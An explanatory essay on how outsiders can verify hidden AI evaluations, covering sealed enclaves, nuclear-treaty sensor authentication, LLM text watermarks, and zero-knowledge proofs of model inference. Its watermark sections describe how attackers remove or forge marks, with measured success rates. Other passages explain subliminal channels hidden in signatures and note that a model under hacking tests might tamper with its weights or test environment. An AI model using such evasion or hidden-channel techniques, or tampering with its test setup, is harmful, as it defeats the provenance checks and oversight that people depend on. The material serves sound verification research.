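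The slowdown rose to 33.4 per cent when Pour Demain added a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute that records a model's internal activity. The encryption mainly slows messages between the ordinary processor and the GPU. Normally the GPU records a long sequence of instructions once and replays it for each new token, which needs few messages. The tool can't copy anything during a replay, so it switches replays off, and the number of messages rises sharply. In a comparison on another setup, turning off replays without using the tool caused nearly all of the slowdown. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a redesigned tool could turn replays off only for the layers under study.

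A third more computing time may be worthwhile, because an ordinary API doesn't allow this kind of test at all. Pour Demain's design would let an auditor record a model's activity, alter that activity to see how the answers change, and trace which parts of the model handle a given question, all without holding a copy of the weights. Controls on what leaves the enclave become more important with such access, because detailed records of a model's internal activity reveal much more about it than a final score does.

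The most advanced models need more than eight GPUs. Trask and colleagues say the next milestone is clusters of many enclaves, for models with more than a trillion parameters. Larger clusters may leak information in new ways. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warned after the rehearsal that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal proprietary details even if nobody could read the messages.

Tests of hacking ability raise a further problem, because the model may attack the software around it. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model altered its weights or its test environment, the enclave's hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. That is hard to reconcile with their description of attestation, in which the enclave measures each layer as it loads and a later change can leave the signed report unchanged. To catch such changes, the enclave would have to keep measuring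 itself throughout the test, and they do not explain how it would do so.

### Adoption since August 2026

Most of the activity since Google's announcement has involved related uses of the same hardware. That month, MLCommons and Google Cloud also launched a confidential version of MedPerf, which tests medical AI on real patients' data. This version exposes neither the data nor the model's code, as Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*. Hospitals must legally protect their records, so they may adopt sealed testing sooner than AI benchmark makers.

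In September, the company OPAQUE released a draft standard that keeps a model's weights encrypted until the receiving hardware proves that it meets the developer's conditions. A developer that trusted this protection might be more willing to send weights to an evaluator's enclave. The public version does not yet justify that trust. Help Net Security found that its 91 checks all run on made-up evidence, so passing them confirms the code's logic but does not test the hardware.

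Sealed tests could be especially useful to governments. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from a workshop on AI verification, notes that evaluators would not have to share sensitive or even classified tests with developers. The American government's classified cyber benchmark is an obvious candidate. An enclave could hide the benchmark's tasks from the companies, but the public still could not see the unpublished rules for deciding which models to review.

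Private inference could be the most important development for hidden tests. Customers send encrypted prompts to a model inside an enclave, and the company running the model cannot read them. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in November it was testing such a service. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have published papers on the idea. If they offered it for their best models, an evaluator could hide its prompts by using an ordinary commercial product, without a special contract or a joint review of code. ARC Prize might then be able to test models it now has to leave out.

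The companies would still want to detect misuse, which is why Anthropic began keeping prompts for 30 days. An evaluator would need to know whether the monitoring software inside the enclave stored anything or sent it elsewhere. Miller describes how outsiders could check this by comparing the hardware's certificates with hashes of public source code and with public logs of what ran and when. Anyone could then verify how the service handled prompts without seeing them.

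Miller also gives a reason to do these checks rather than rely on the label. The security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use the secrets. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, afterwards disconnected three of them. One was apparently Phala, which runs models only in enclaves. The disconnection doesn't show how any secret escaped, or that the enclave failed. An enclave protects a prompt only if the sender encrypts it for the attested machine, and any intermediary that receives the prompt in plain text can still leak it.

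## Whether the power to check is also the power to forge or evade

Anyone can check the signature on an enclave's certificate without being able to forge it, but a person who can re-mark a hidden test could also cheat on it. Engineers have tried to build systems that let people check results without enabling them to cheat. They largely succeeded with sensors for nuclear treaties and have partly succeeded with watermarks for AI-generated text.

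### A seismometer in a rival's territory

In the early 1970s, Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, was working on seismic stations that would detect underground nuclear explosions from Soviet territory, to verify a proposed treaty banning all nuclear tests. Gustavus Simmons's *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* describes what each side needed. The United States, as the monitor, had to know that the readings came from its own sensor and that nobody had altered them, while the Soviet Union, as the host, needed to be sure that the sensor was sending only seismic readings.

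Protecting the instruments was fairly simple. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of a security textbook, describes seismometers sealed in a steel tube and lowered into a drill hole, which was then backfilled with concrete. The seismometers would record the vibrations from any attempt to dig them out. But the readings had to leave the country through equipment that the host could reach.

Nobody had yet published a public-key system, so the designers had to use a single secret key both to protect a message and to check it. If the sensor encrypted its readings and only the Americans had the key, the Soviets could not tell what it was sending. If the Soviets also had the key, they could read every message before it left, but they could also withhold the record of an explosion and encrypt a false record showing none. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) explains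 that a host who had the key in advance could create a forgery that nobody could detect.

Simmons and two colleagues found a compromise in 1972. The sensor would send its readings unencrypted, followed by an authenticator, a short code calculated from the whole message with a secret key. The host could read the data immediately, but the authenticator would look like random digits. After the message was sent, the monitor would give the host the key for that message, and the host could recalculate the authenticator to confirm that the authenticator contained nothing else.

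Each side relied on the same mathematical problem being hard. To forge a reading, the host would have to work out the key from earlier data and authenticators. To hide a message in the authenticator, the monitor would have to find a key that turned the given data into the digits it wanted to send. Simmons points out that the two sides could therefore trust the system equally.

The host still had to trust the monitor until the key arrived. The designers could shorten the wait by using a new key for each small block of data, but it would still last at least as long as a satellite signal's round trip.

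### Two keys instead of one

The later design removed the wait by using public-key cryptography. The sensor encrypts each message with a secret key, which it erases if anyone tampers with the package. The monitor gives the matching decryption key to the host and to any third party that wants to check the data. The host can decrypt every message before letting it leave the country, but cannot forge one.

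The monitor recognises a genuine message by information it expects to find there, such as the station's number, the date, the time and a message number. In a small example from Simmons, a sensor adds 16 zeros to the end of a 48-bit reading and encrypts all 64 bits. If the host invents an encrypted message, decrypting it will produce effectively 64 random bits. The chance that the last 16 are all zeros is 1 in 2<sup>16</sup>, or 1 in 65,536, and each extra zero halves that chance.

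Pierson and Robertson (2015), in *Authentication Without Secrets*, explain why this division makes a system easier to protect. A secret key gives no protection once an opponent learns it. A public key only has to be protected against alteration, which is easier because many people can hold copies and compare them. Pierson and Robertson call such information an "integret" rather than a secret. An opponent who extracted the signing key from the borehole could still sign anything.

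By 1996, Sandia had come to recommend public keys for the test-ban treaty's international monitoring system. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* advised using them to protect the data at every critical station.

### Who could have written the message?

A two-key sensor would convince the Americans that a reading was genuine, but it might not convince anyone else. The Americans had the secret key, so they could have forged a record of an explosion. If they accused the Soviet Union of a secret test, the Soviet Union could call the evidence a fabrication, and the Americans would have no way to disprove this. This weakness would matter if the United States wanted the United Nations to act, though Simmons notes that it would not matter if the United States simply planned to leave the treaty, because it would then only have to convince itself.

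A government could also disown a genuine message by claiming that the official in charge of the key had defected. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, the keys therefore had to be generated inside the package after both sides had sealed it, so that no official ever had them.

Both sides then had to trust the package, and the side that had not built it would suspect hidden functions. Under one proposal, the builder would supply several units and the other side would choose some to take apart. If the builder rigged one of ten units and the other side opened nine at random, the rigged unit would be the one installed in the ground one time in ten. If the builder rigged two or more, the other side would be certain to open at least one.

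Because the parties doubted one another's equipment, Sandia eventually chained several devices together. The host, the monitor and an arbiter would each build a device with its own secret key. The readings would pass through all three devices, and each would add a layer of encryption. Everyone would receive all three decryption keys and could read and check the data, but a forger would need all three secret keys. The host could not cast doubt on an incriminating message by publishing its own secret key, because it could not have produced the other two layers.

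*How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* calls this a complete technical solution, reached after nearly two decades of work. The solution assumes that the sensor records accurately. If the host and the arbiter both lie, the monitor will still know which messages are genuine but won't be able to persuade outsiders.

### Messages hidden in signatures

The host checked each message by decrypting it and confirming that it contained only the expected reading. Simmons discovered that a message could pass this check and still carry hidden information. If two different encrypted messages both decrypt to the same reading, the sender can use one to mean 0 and the other to mean 1. The host sees nothing wrong, while an accomplice who knows the code receives an extra bit. Simmons called this a subliminal channel.

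Some digital signature schemes have far more room for hidden messages because the same document has an enormous number of valid signatures. In a scheme by Taher ElGamal, the signer picks a random number r, calculates a number x from it, and then finds the y that satisfies

m = ux + ry (mod p − 1)

Here m is the document, u is the signer's secret key and p is a public prime number. The signature is the pair x and y. A dishonest signer can use a secret message in place of the random r. An accomplice who knows u can then solve the equation for r and read the message. Simmons found that the hidden message could be as long as the open one, and that the signature would pass every public check.

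*Nuclear Command and Control* describes how information hidden in signatures might have undermined an American plan from the late 1970s to move 100 missiles secretly among 1,000 silos. A Soviet sensor in each silo would report one signed bit, showing whether the silo held a missile. Ten hidden bits would have been enough to identify the silo, since 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. A sensor could have kept trying random numbers until ten agreed bits of the signature encoded its location, which would take about 1,000 attempts.

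The history behind this example is doubtful. Simmons published his account about 20 years after the discovery, and ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) reports a reader's suggestion that Simmons had confused two kinds of missile. The mathematics doesn't depend on the story. The remedy is a scheme that gives the signer no choice about what the signature looks like, such as fully deterministic RSA.

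### A watermark made of word choices

A watermark in AI-generated text is a pattern that software can find but readers don't notice. Schools might use one to identify essays that students didn't write, and websites to filter spam. As with the seismic sensor, outsiders want to check where a message came from. But the usual watermarks use the same key to add the pattern and to detect it.

In a widely used watermark design by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the software combines a secret key with the last few tokens before the model chooses each new one. This produces a random-looking number that determines how the vocabulary is divided into a "green" list and a "red" list. The software then adds a bonus, δ, to the model's score for every green token. If δ is 2, the odds of choosing a green token over a red one rise by a factor of e<sup>2</sup>, or about 7.4. If a green word and a red word were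 equally likely before, the model will now choose the green one about 88 per cent of the time. If only one word makes sense, the bonus makes little difference, so predictable text carries a weaker watermark.

A detector with the same key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens. It then calculates

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where T is the number of tokens checked, g is the number that are green, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on each green list. The top of the fraction is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce, and the bottom is the standard deviation of that number.

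Suppose a text has 200 tokens, of which 130 are green, and each green list holds half of the vocabulary. Chance alone would make about 100 tokens green, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07. The score is the excess of 30 green tokens divided by 7.07, or about 4.2. If each token is an independent coin toss, text written without the key would score this high about once in 75,000 times. A service that used this score as its threshold and checked a million human-written texts of this length would wrongly flag about a dozen.

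Anyone with the key needed to count green tokens can also use it to forge or evade the watermark. A forger can write a text full of green tokens and blame the AI company for it, while an evader can remove green tokens from an AI's text. Suppose the detector flags any text that scores above 3.1, which should wrongly flag about one human text in 1,000. With the key, an evader could get the 200-token text below that threshold by replacing nine green tokens with red ones. Without the key, the evader would have to replace tokens blindly. About 65 per cent of the tokens removed would be green, but so would half of the replacements, so it would take about 60 changes to lose nine green tokens. In practice, each edit also changes the lists for the next few tokens, which makes evasion easier with or without the key.

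Unlike a sensor's signature, which should fail if anybody changes a single character, a watermark has to survive small edits. Otherwise a student could remove it by changing a few words. This tolerance also helps forgers, who can take a text the model really wrote, insert somebody's name into a damaging sentence, and leave the watermark largely intact. A watermark can therefore be good evidence that a model wrote most of a text, but not that it wrote any particular word.

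### What a public detector gives away

AI companies usually keep their watermark detectors private because they assume that a public one would help people remove or forge the watermark. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, measured how much a public detector would help. They had a model write watermarked answers to 1,000 questions, averaging 360 tokens per answer. They then tried to remove those watermarks and to add watermarks to answers written by people. They set their detectors to flag one unmarked text in 1,000.

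Some of their simulated attackers had no detector. Others could use one that answered only yes or no, or one that revealed the score of every token. For a version of the green-list watermark with a bonus of 2 and a quarter of the vocabulary on each list, these were the success rates:

| Attack | No detector | Yes-or-no detector | Token scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove by rephrasing the text | 90.1% | 96.1% | 100.0% |
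| Remove by editing 10% of words | 8.6% | 10.7% | 15.9% |
| Forge by rephrasing the text | 0.4% | 1.1% | 78.6% |
| Forge by editing 10% of words | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.3% |

Rephrasing removed most of the watermarks without access to a detector, so keeping the detector secret did little to prevent removal. Attackers who could get yes-or-no answers from the detector mainly learned when they could stop, which let them change the text less. Forgers learned almost nothing from these answers, because the detector keeps answering "no" for a human-written text until an adjustment happens to push it past the threshold.

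Token scores made forgery practical. They were even more useful against a different watermark with two keys, where editing 10 per cent of the words removed 97.8 per cent of the marks, compared with 6.7 per cent without a detector. Publishing one overall probability for each text would be about as risky, because an attacker can add or remove a word and see how much the probability changes.

A private detector does not rule out forgery either. Attackers can collect many watermarked texts and learn the pattern from them. When Milis and colleagues tried this, they could forge most texts if the watermark's lists depended on the previous two tokens, but at most 3 per cent if the lists depended on the previous three. In that case, the watermark's design mattered more than the detector's secrecy.

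These distinctions matter to lawmakers. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act covers machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, and in 2026 the European Commission issued a code of practice on its transparency. A California law enacted in September 2024 covers detection tools as well as disclosure. Milis and colleagues cite both laws as requiring content to be detectable as well as marked, but most companies still keep their detectors private. Their evidence suggests that a company required to provide public detection could offer a query-limited yes-or-no service at little extra risk, while publishing the full detector would be much more dangerous.

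### Putting a signature in the text

The most direct way to let people check a watermark without being able to forge it would be to build it from a digital signature. Fairoze and colleagues have designed such watermarks. The company embeds the mark with a private key, and anyone can detect it with the public key. This would give text the same protection as the two-key seismic sensor.

Using signatures in watermarks is difficult because signatures break easily and a watermark has to survive editing. According to Milis and colleagues, one version of the design needs an unbroken stretch of the original text to survive, so edits scattered throughout a document could destroy the watermark. Another is impractical for predictable text, where the model has few words to choose between and so little room to embed anything. They conclude that no cryptographic watermark is yet robust, fast and publicly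 checkable at once.

Milis and colleagues describe the design's embedded signatures as unforgeable, but Duan, Xiang and Zhang (2025) object in *PVMark* that detection relies on features of the text, which a forger could exploit. Both could be right if the signature itself can't be forged but the way it is attached lets someone move it to another text with the same features.

Other researchers have tried to get the same separation without signatures by training one neural network to embed the watermark and another to detect it. The company would publish only the detector. Duan and colleagues warn that an attacker could use the detector to train a copy of the secret embedding network, at least when the watermark depends on only a few preceding tokens.

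### Proving that a private detector ran correctly

*PVMark* addresses disputes over the result of a private watermark detector. Suppose an AI company sues a rival for copying its model, citing its watermark in the rival's output as evidence. The company could show the court its key, but the watermark would be ruined if the key leaked. Without the key, the court has to trust the company's count of green tokens.

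Duan and colleagues have the company run the detector itself and attach a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the court that the calculation was correct without revealing the key. The proof covers each step of detection, including the hashing that assigns tokens to lists, the comparison that determines whether a token is green, and the final sum.

Proving an ordinary computation this way takes much more work than running it, so Duan and colleagues simplified the watermark. The original method sorts the whole vocabulary to find the green list. Theirs avoids sorting by hashing each token and counting it as green if the hash is below a fixed threshold. Checking a long text still repeats the same calculation for every token, so they also use a technique called folding, which merges two of these calculations into one with a random multiplier. After enough merges, the company needs to prove only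 one combined calculation and the merging steps.

*PVMark* implements versions of three watermarks, using three hash functions and four proof systems. Its changes affect both how the model writes the watermark and how the detector reads it, so a company can't use *PVMark* to prove anything about text it marked with the original functions.

The court also has to know that the company did not choose its key after seeing the text. A company that tried 75,000 random keys on an innocent 200-token text should expect to find about one that gives a score of 4.2. It could then produce a valid proof. Publishing a hash of the key before the dispute would prevent this, provided the proof shows that the detector used the key that matches the hash.

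Even with that precaution, the company could have written the disputed text itself. It has the key, just as the Americans had the key to the two-key sensor, and the proof does not show who used the model. The court would need separate evidence that the text came from the rival. Members of the public can verify the proofs that the company chooses to produce, but they cannot use *PVMark* to check a new text, because only someone with the key can run the detector.

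### Giving the key to several detectors

A company could instead appoint several detectors, such as a court expert, a regulator and a newspaper association. If they all had the same key, a member of the public could get a second opinion when one made a mistake. But each detector could also forge the watermark or leak the key.

Giving each detector a separate key would limit the damage a dishonest one could do. The software could choose one of the keys at random for each token, so that every detector found its own faint pattern. A dishonest detector could forge only its own pattern, and the others would not confirm the text. This resembles the chain of devices that Sandia proposed, where a forger needed every key.

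Giving each detector its own key requires much longer texts. In the example with 130 green tokens out of 200, the watermark raised the green share from 50 to 65 per cent. With two keys, each affects only half of the tokens, so each detector measures a green share of about 57.5 per cent and its score falls from 4.2 to 2.1. A score of 4.2 would then require 800 tokens. With ten keys, it would require 20,000, which is longer than most essays or news articles. The length required grows with the square of the number of detectors.

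Secret sharing avoids that drawback. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes how two cryptographers independently found ways in 1979 to split a key into pieces so that, for example, any two of five holders can reconstruct it. No single holder can then forge the watermark or leak its key. However, the pieces must be combined for each check, and in a simple version whoever operates the computer that combines them gets the whole key.

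### Publishing half of a watermark

Milis and colleagues propose using two keys and publishing one of them. Anyone could check a text with the published key, while the company would use both keys for its own checks. The idea comes from video watermarking in the 1990s. Their main experiments use TextSeal, a watermark from Meta, where several of them work.

An attacker who uses the public detector will change the public half of the watermark more than the private half. The company can therefore look for an imbalance by calculating

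D = S<sub>pub</sub> − S<sub>priv</sub>

where the two terms are the text's total scores under the public and private keys. In an untouched text, each token is as likely to score higher under one key as under the other, so the differences should roughly cancel. To judge whether D is suspiciously large, the company randomly reverses the plus and minus signs of the individual differences, adds them up again, and repeats this many times. If very few of the random totals are as extreme as the real one, someone has probably tampered with the text. A high public score suggests forgery, and a low one suggests removal.

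This caught most forgeries by attackers who ignored the private half. Milis and colleagues also simulated a more careful attacker, who had the public token scores and tried to alter the verdict without creating a large imbalance. When this attacker edited up to 20 per cent of the words, as many as 44.7 per cent of its forgeries passed both of the company's tests. When it rephrased the text, it removed the watermark up to 98.7 per cent of the time, compared with 80.7 per cent for an attacker with no detector.

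Watermarks were harder to remove when the public detector answered only yes or no. A careful attacker then removed them about as often as one without access to a detector. Milis and colleagues conclude that public detection poses a real but bounded risk. Their evidence supports this more strongly for a yes-or-no detector than for one that publishes scores.

If the public detector wrongly linked someone to an AI-generated text, that person would still depend on the company, because only the company can run the test for tampering. The company might prefer not to announce that its watermark had been forged. A court could ask it for a zero-knowledge proof of that test as well, although Milis and colleagues do not propose one.

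| Approach | Who can check a new text | Who could forge the mark | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature in the text | Anyone | By design, only the company | Edits can destroy it |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The company, though anyone can verify its proof | The company | Needs the company's cooperation |
| Several detectors, separate keys | Each detector | The company, or all detectors together | Needs much longer texts |
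| Half-public watermark | Anyone, using the public half | The company, and some attackers with public scores | The company alone can test for tampering |

### Signing a test result

The treaty designs suggest how to protect the result of a hidden test. In the invented case, the evaluator could record the score of 730 with the settings and the hashes of the test and the model, much as in Schnabl and colleagues' certificate. The evaluator, the developer and the regulator could each sign the record. Anyone could check the signatures with public keys, and nobody could change the score later without all three secret keys. After signing, the developer could not easily claim that the evaluator had tested an older version of its model.

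Repeating the test on several companies' enclaves would expose more of it, but adding signatures would not, because the signers would need to see only the record. However, a regulator that had seen only the record could not confirm that the test was marked correctly. Its signature would show only which figures it had received and when.

Signatures on results from a sealed machine need the same care as signatures from a sensor. If the signing software can choose among many valid signatures, it could use that choice to leak information a few bits at a time, perhaps the answer to a prompt or which prompt comes next. A fixed signature format and public source code would make this harder.

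The seismic sensor was an easier problem in one important respect, because its readings did not have to be secret and the host was entitled to see all of them. The designers could therefore give everyone the means to check the data and keep only the signing key secret. But an evaluator has to hide the test questions from the company that operates the model. Signatures can protect the score, but anyone who wants to rerun the test still needs the questions.

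## What outsiders can confirm about a test they cannot see

If the evaluator prepares before the run, outsiders can use different tools to check whether the evaluator fixed the test in advance, ran it on the stated model, marked it correctly and reported every run. They can do this without rerunning the test.

### Fixing the test in advance

If the evaluator in the invented case publishes a hash of the test before the run, it can't quietly drop prompts afterwards. But the hash needs a public date, and everyone has to know which hash counts. Otherwise the evaluator could publish 20 hashes for 20 versions of the test and later point to the one that suited it.

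Nobody can check a hash of the whole file without seeing the whole file. A hash tree avoids this by letting the evaluator reveal one item at a time. The evaluator pads its list with blanks to 1,024 items, hashes each item, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. That leaves 512 hashes, then 256, and after ten rounds a single hash called the root. The two rules are

leaf = H(item number, salt, prompt, answer)

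parent = H(left hash, right hash)

where H is a hash function and the salt is a random number. The evaluator publishes only the root. To open item 412 later, it releases the prompt, the answer, the salt and the ten neighbouring hashes on the path from that leaf to the root. Anyone can repeat the ten steps and compare the result with the published root. With SHA-256, the ten hashes take up 320 bytes.

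The salt protects the items that stay closed. Suppose the test is multiple-choice and the developer has logged the prompts. When the evaluator opens one item, it also reveals the hash of the item next to it. Without a salt, the developer could hash the logged prompts with the answers A, B, C and D until one combination matched, revealing the correct answer. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, notes that a hash hides a file only if its contents are too unpredictable to guess. Adding a salt of 128 random bits makes an item's contents that unpredictable, even if its answer is a single letter. Each item needs its own salt, because opening an item reveals its salt.

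### The price of opening items

*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) uses commitments to let an auditor check the quality of a private benchmark. The benchmark's owner commits to every item, the auditor picks some at random, and the owner opens those. If more than 5 per cent of the items were faulty, the chance that 100 randomly chosen items would all pass is less than about 0.006.

A smaller sample may be enough. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 items in the invented case are faulty, or 5 per cent. Each random item has a 95 per cent chance of being sound, so the chance that 60 of them include at least one faulty item is

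1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup> ≈ 0.95

The true figure is slightly higher, because nobody draws the same item twice. The same formula gives very different results for other shares of faulty items:

| Share of items with faults | Chance that 60 items include one | Items needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 16% (the minimum in SWE-bench Verified) | Over 99.9% | 18 |
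| 42% (FrontierMath before its correction) | Over 99.9% | 6 |

Six randomly chosen FrontierMath problems would probably have included a faulty one, but someone would still have had to recognise the fault. If 5 per cent of a test's items are faulty and reviewers notice only half of the faults they see, the chance of catching at least one in a random sample of 60 falls from 95 to 78 per cent. A sample also gives only a rough estimate of the fault rate. Three faulty items out of 60 would suggest a rate of 5 per cent, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 1 to 14 per cent.

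If the evaluator reveals the 60 items to the public, the developer can read them too, so the evaluator has to write new hidden items to replace them. The evaluator could instead show the items only to an appointed checker, as in Rajore and colleagues' scheme, and keep using them. The journalist would then have to trust the checker's opinion of the items.

### Who draws the sample, and when

An evaluator that chose the sample itself could pick 60 sound items. Requiring it to choose at random would not prevent this if it could redraw in private. If 5 per cent of items were faulty, about one in 22 random samples of that size would contain none, so a computer would find a clean sample almost immediately.

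The rival, by contrast, wants to find faults, but it might also ask for the items most useful for training its next model. Choosing the items at random would be safer. Before the run, the parties could agree on a particular future public lottery and a published formula that turns its winning numbers into 60 item numbers.

The evaluator has to publish the root before anyone draws the sample, or it could repair only the items it knew it would have to show. Nobody should draw the sample until the developer's model has taken the test and the evaluator has recorded the score. If the evaluator opened the items earlier, the developer could train on them, and the evaluator would have to leave them out of the score. If the evaluator refuses to open an item after the draw, outsiders should count it as faulty.

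A commitment alone doesn't show that the evaluator used the committed test. Rajore and colleagues point out that a dishonest owner could show the auditor a good benchmark and then run a poor one. They propose giving the auditor and the developer the same commitment and requiring proof that the evaluation used it. In an enclave, the software can simply hash the test before running it. In an ordinary API test, the developer could check the revealed prompts against any logs it had kept.

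### Tying the answers to a model

Outsiders also need evidence that the answers came from the stated model. An enclave can attest to this, but outsiders then have to trust the chip's manufacturer. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require that trust, because it is a mathematical argument they can check on their own computers.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies such proofs to test scores. The developer publishes a hash of its model's weights and runs the model on a public set of questions. For each answer, the developer produces a proof that weights with that hash produce that answer to the question. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights, although it reveals the model's general architecture.

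The developer's simplest option is to publish every answer with its proof, so that anyone can calculate the score. Outsiders can also use the answers to look for things the developer did not report, such as whether a face recognition model does worse on some groups of people. But a competitor could use the answers to train an imitation. The developer can instead add another proof that covers the marking and reveals only the final score. This requires more computing and hides any differences between groups.

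Either version proves that a model exists that achieves the score, but not that the developer obtained the score honestly. South and colleagues use public test inputs, so a developer could train its model on the answers, score 100 per cent and produce a valid proof.

### The largest models with proofs

South and colleagues demonstrated their method on small models, including a language model that needed a separate proof for every token it generated. They used a toolkit called EZKL, which later researchers found hard to scale up. In the *NanoZK* (2026) experiments, EZKL could not handle models wider than 512 numbers on a machine with 64 gigabytes of memory.

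In 2025, such proofs were still slow and limited to fairly small models. The system in *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, hides a model's parameters and took about 22 seconds to prove a run of GPT-2. The largest model among the 2025 results was Llama-3 8B. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a preprint that put the proving time for that model at 150 seconds per token on one processor core, but the preprint described no experimental setup and had not been peer reviewed. At that rate, proving 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each would take one core more than two years.

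In April 2026, Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, called such proofs computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. Two systems described in November, MoonMath.ai's Sable and Anthropic's FlashProve, changed that. The FlashProve results reported here come from a competitor's account, Solberg (2026), in *Sable*.

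| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model by total parameters | Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B, about 32 billion | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion, of which each token uses about 16 billion |
| Reported speed on one GPU | 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds | About 111 tokens per second, in batches |
| Longest text tested | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |
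| What the proof covers | Every generated token, including random sampling | One token by default, or a whole reply under a looser standard |

If each exchange of prompt and answer in the invented case filled FlashProve's 1,024 tokens, 1,000 exchanges would take one GPU about two and a half hours at the reported speed. But hacking tasks often involve much longer exchanges. At Sable's speed for 16,384 tokens, 1,000 exchanges would take one GPU about four and a half days and cost roughly $275.

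Sable suits auditors of open-weight models better than companies that keep their weights secret, because each proof reveals a little about the weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely. The proofs are also large, at 134.8 mebibytes for 4,096 tokens, though an ordinary processor core can check one in 19 seconds. FlashProve's proofs hide the weights and take up only about 19 megabytes per request, but they don't cover random sampling. If a developer cuts an answer short, the proof still passes as a proof of the shorter answer.

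### A proof about a copy

Both systems prove the behaviour of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because a proof needs a calculation with exactly one right answer. Ordinary models use rounded decimals, and their results can change slightly with the order in which the hardware adds the numbers.

The whole-number version is a slightly different model from the original. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B gave the highest probability to the same next token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions in a standard text. Scores may differ much less, since Sable's versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU. A gap of 1.6 points would still be more than half of the developer's lead over its rival in the invented case. The proof covers only the whole-number version's score, so the developer would have to sell that version or show separately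 that it behaves like the original.

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, proposes checking the ordinary model instead. The company's servers record what they compute while they answer, and a later proof covers a random sample of the steps. If a share σ of the work is wrong and the proof checks k steps, the chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − σ)<sup>k</sup>

which is the same formula as for opening test items. The sampling makes small deviations hard to catch. With Song's default settings, a company could skip almost half of the computation without a guarantee that anyone would notice, although replacing the whole model would almost certainly fail. Checking for smaller deviations requires more samples and longer proofs. The fastest version took 450 seconds of GPU time to prove a response from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and part of its zero-knowledge argument is unfinished.

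Other researchers accept less certainty in exchange for speed. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that puts a model's internal calculations in a hash tree and opens a few of them for checking. Committing to a run took 5.8 milliseconds, and each opening took a small fraction of a millisecond. An older zero-knowledge system, zkLLM, took 388.3 seconds to prove a run of a 7-billion-parameter model. But the openings reveal some of the model's weights, and checking only a few calculations can miss an error in the others.

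### Hiding the test as well as the model

None of these proofs would keep the test from the developer. A zero-knowledge proof hides information from the person who checks it, but the person who creates it has to know every input to the calculation. To prove how its model answered 1,000 prompts, the developer needs the prompts, and if the evaluator created the proof instead, it would need the model's weights.

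The developer could still keep the prompts from the public. It could receive them through its API, as it does now, and prove that they match the evaluator's published root. The journalist could then confirm the answers without learning the prompts. The evaluator would still depend on the developer's promise not to train on the prompts.

Secure multi-party computation can hide the questions from the developer too. The two sides' computers exchange scrambled numbers and calculate the result together, without either side seeing the other's input. Rajore and colleagues measured the cost for several models, including Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters:

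| Method | Time per question | Data sent for 5,153 questions |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted third party holds both secrets | 0.053 seconds | 26 gigabytes |
| Enclave | 0.054 seconds | 26 gigabytes |
| Multi-party computation | 12.3 seconds | About 199,000 gigabytes |

Each question requires about 39 gigabytes of traffic. Stricter versions exist, but the efficient version assumes that both sides run the agreed program faithfully, so it protects their secrets without proving to outsiders that the developer used the right model.

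Long answers are harder still because the model has to repeat the calculation for every token. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, cite reported times of hundreds of seconds per token for private cryptographic methods. Even at 100 seconds per token, producing the 500,000 tokens in the invented case one after another would take about 19 months. For now, an enclave is the practical way to hide both a large model and a long test.

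### Checking the marks

Marking is easier to prove because the evaluator holds the secret answer key and can create the proof itself. The evaluator could commit to the key before the run, receive answers signed by the developer, and prove that 730 of them are correct under the committed key. *PVMark* does something similar for a private watermark detector.

The amount of computing required depends on how the evaluator marks the test. Comparing a short answer with a key takes very little. To mark an exploit, the evaluator may have to run it against a real program, and Imamura considers zero-knowledge proofs impractical for software testing on that scale. If an AI model does the marking, the evaluator has to prove that model's work as well.

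Random checks are an alternative that takes fewer resources. Before the draw, the evaluator commits to the developer's signed answers and publishes a pass or fail for each of the 1,000 item numbers. Anyone can add up the passes and confirm that there are 730. After the draw, the evaluator opens the 60 chosen items and the developer's answers to them, so outsiders can mark those answers again.

If the evaluator had turned 30 failures into passes, enough to account for the whole 3-point lead over the rival, the sample would include at least one of them about 84 per cent of the time. The check could miss a mistake that the evaluator made in both the answer key and the mark, because the two would agree. To catch it, the outsiders would need to work out the answers themselves.

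### Showing that no run is missing

In Imamura's system, an enclave runs automated checks on secret software or model weights and signs the results. The signed certificate shows that one audit, with particular settings, gave a particular result. It doesn't show that "no audit ever failed", so a developer with several certificates can publish the best one and withhold the rest. Imamura calls this selective disclosure. Better signatures or stronger proofs would not prevent this, because every certificate involved is genuine.

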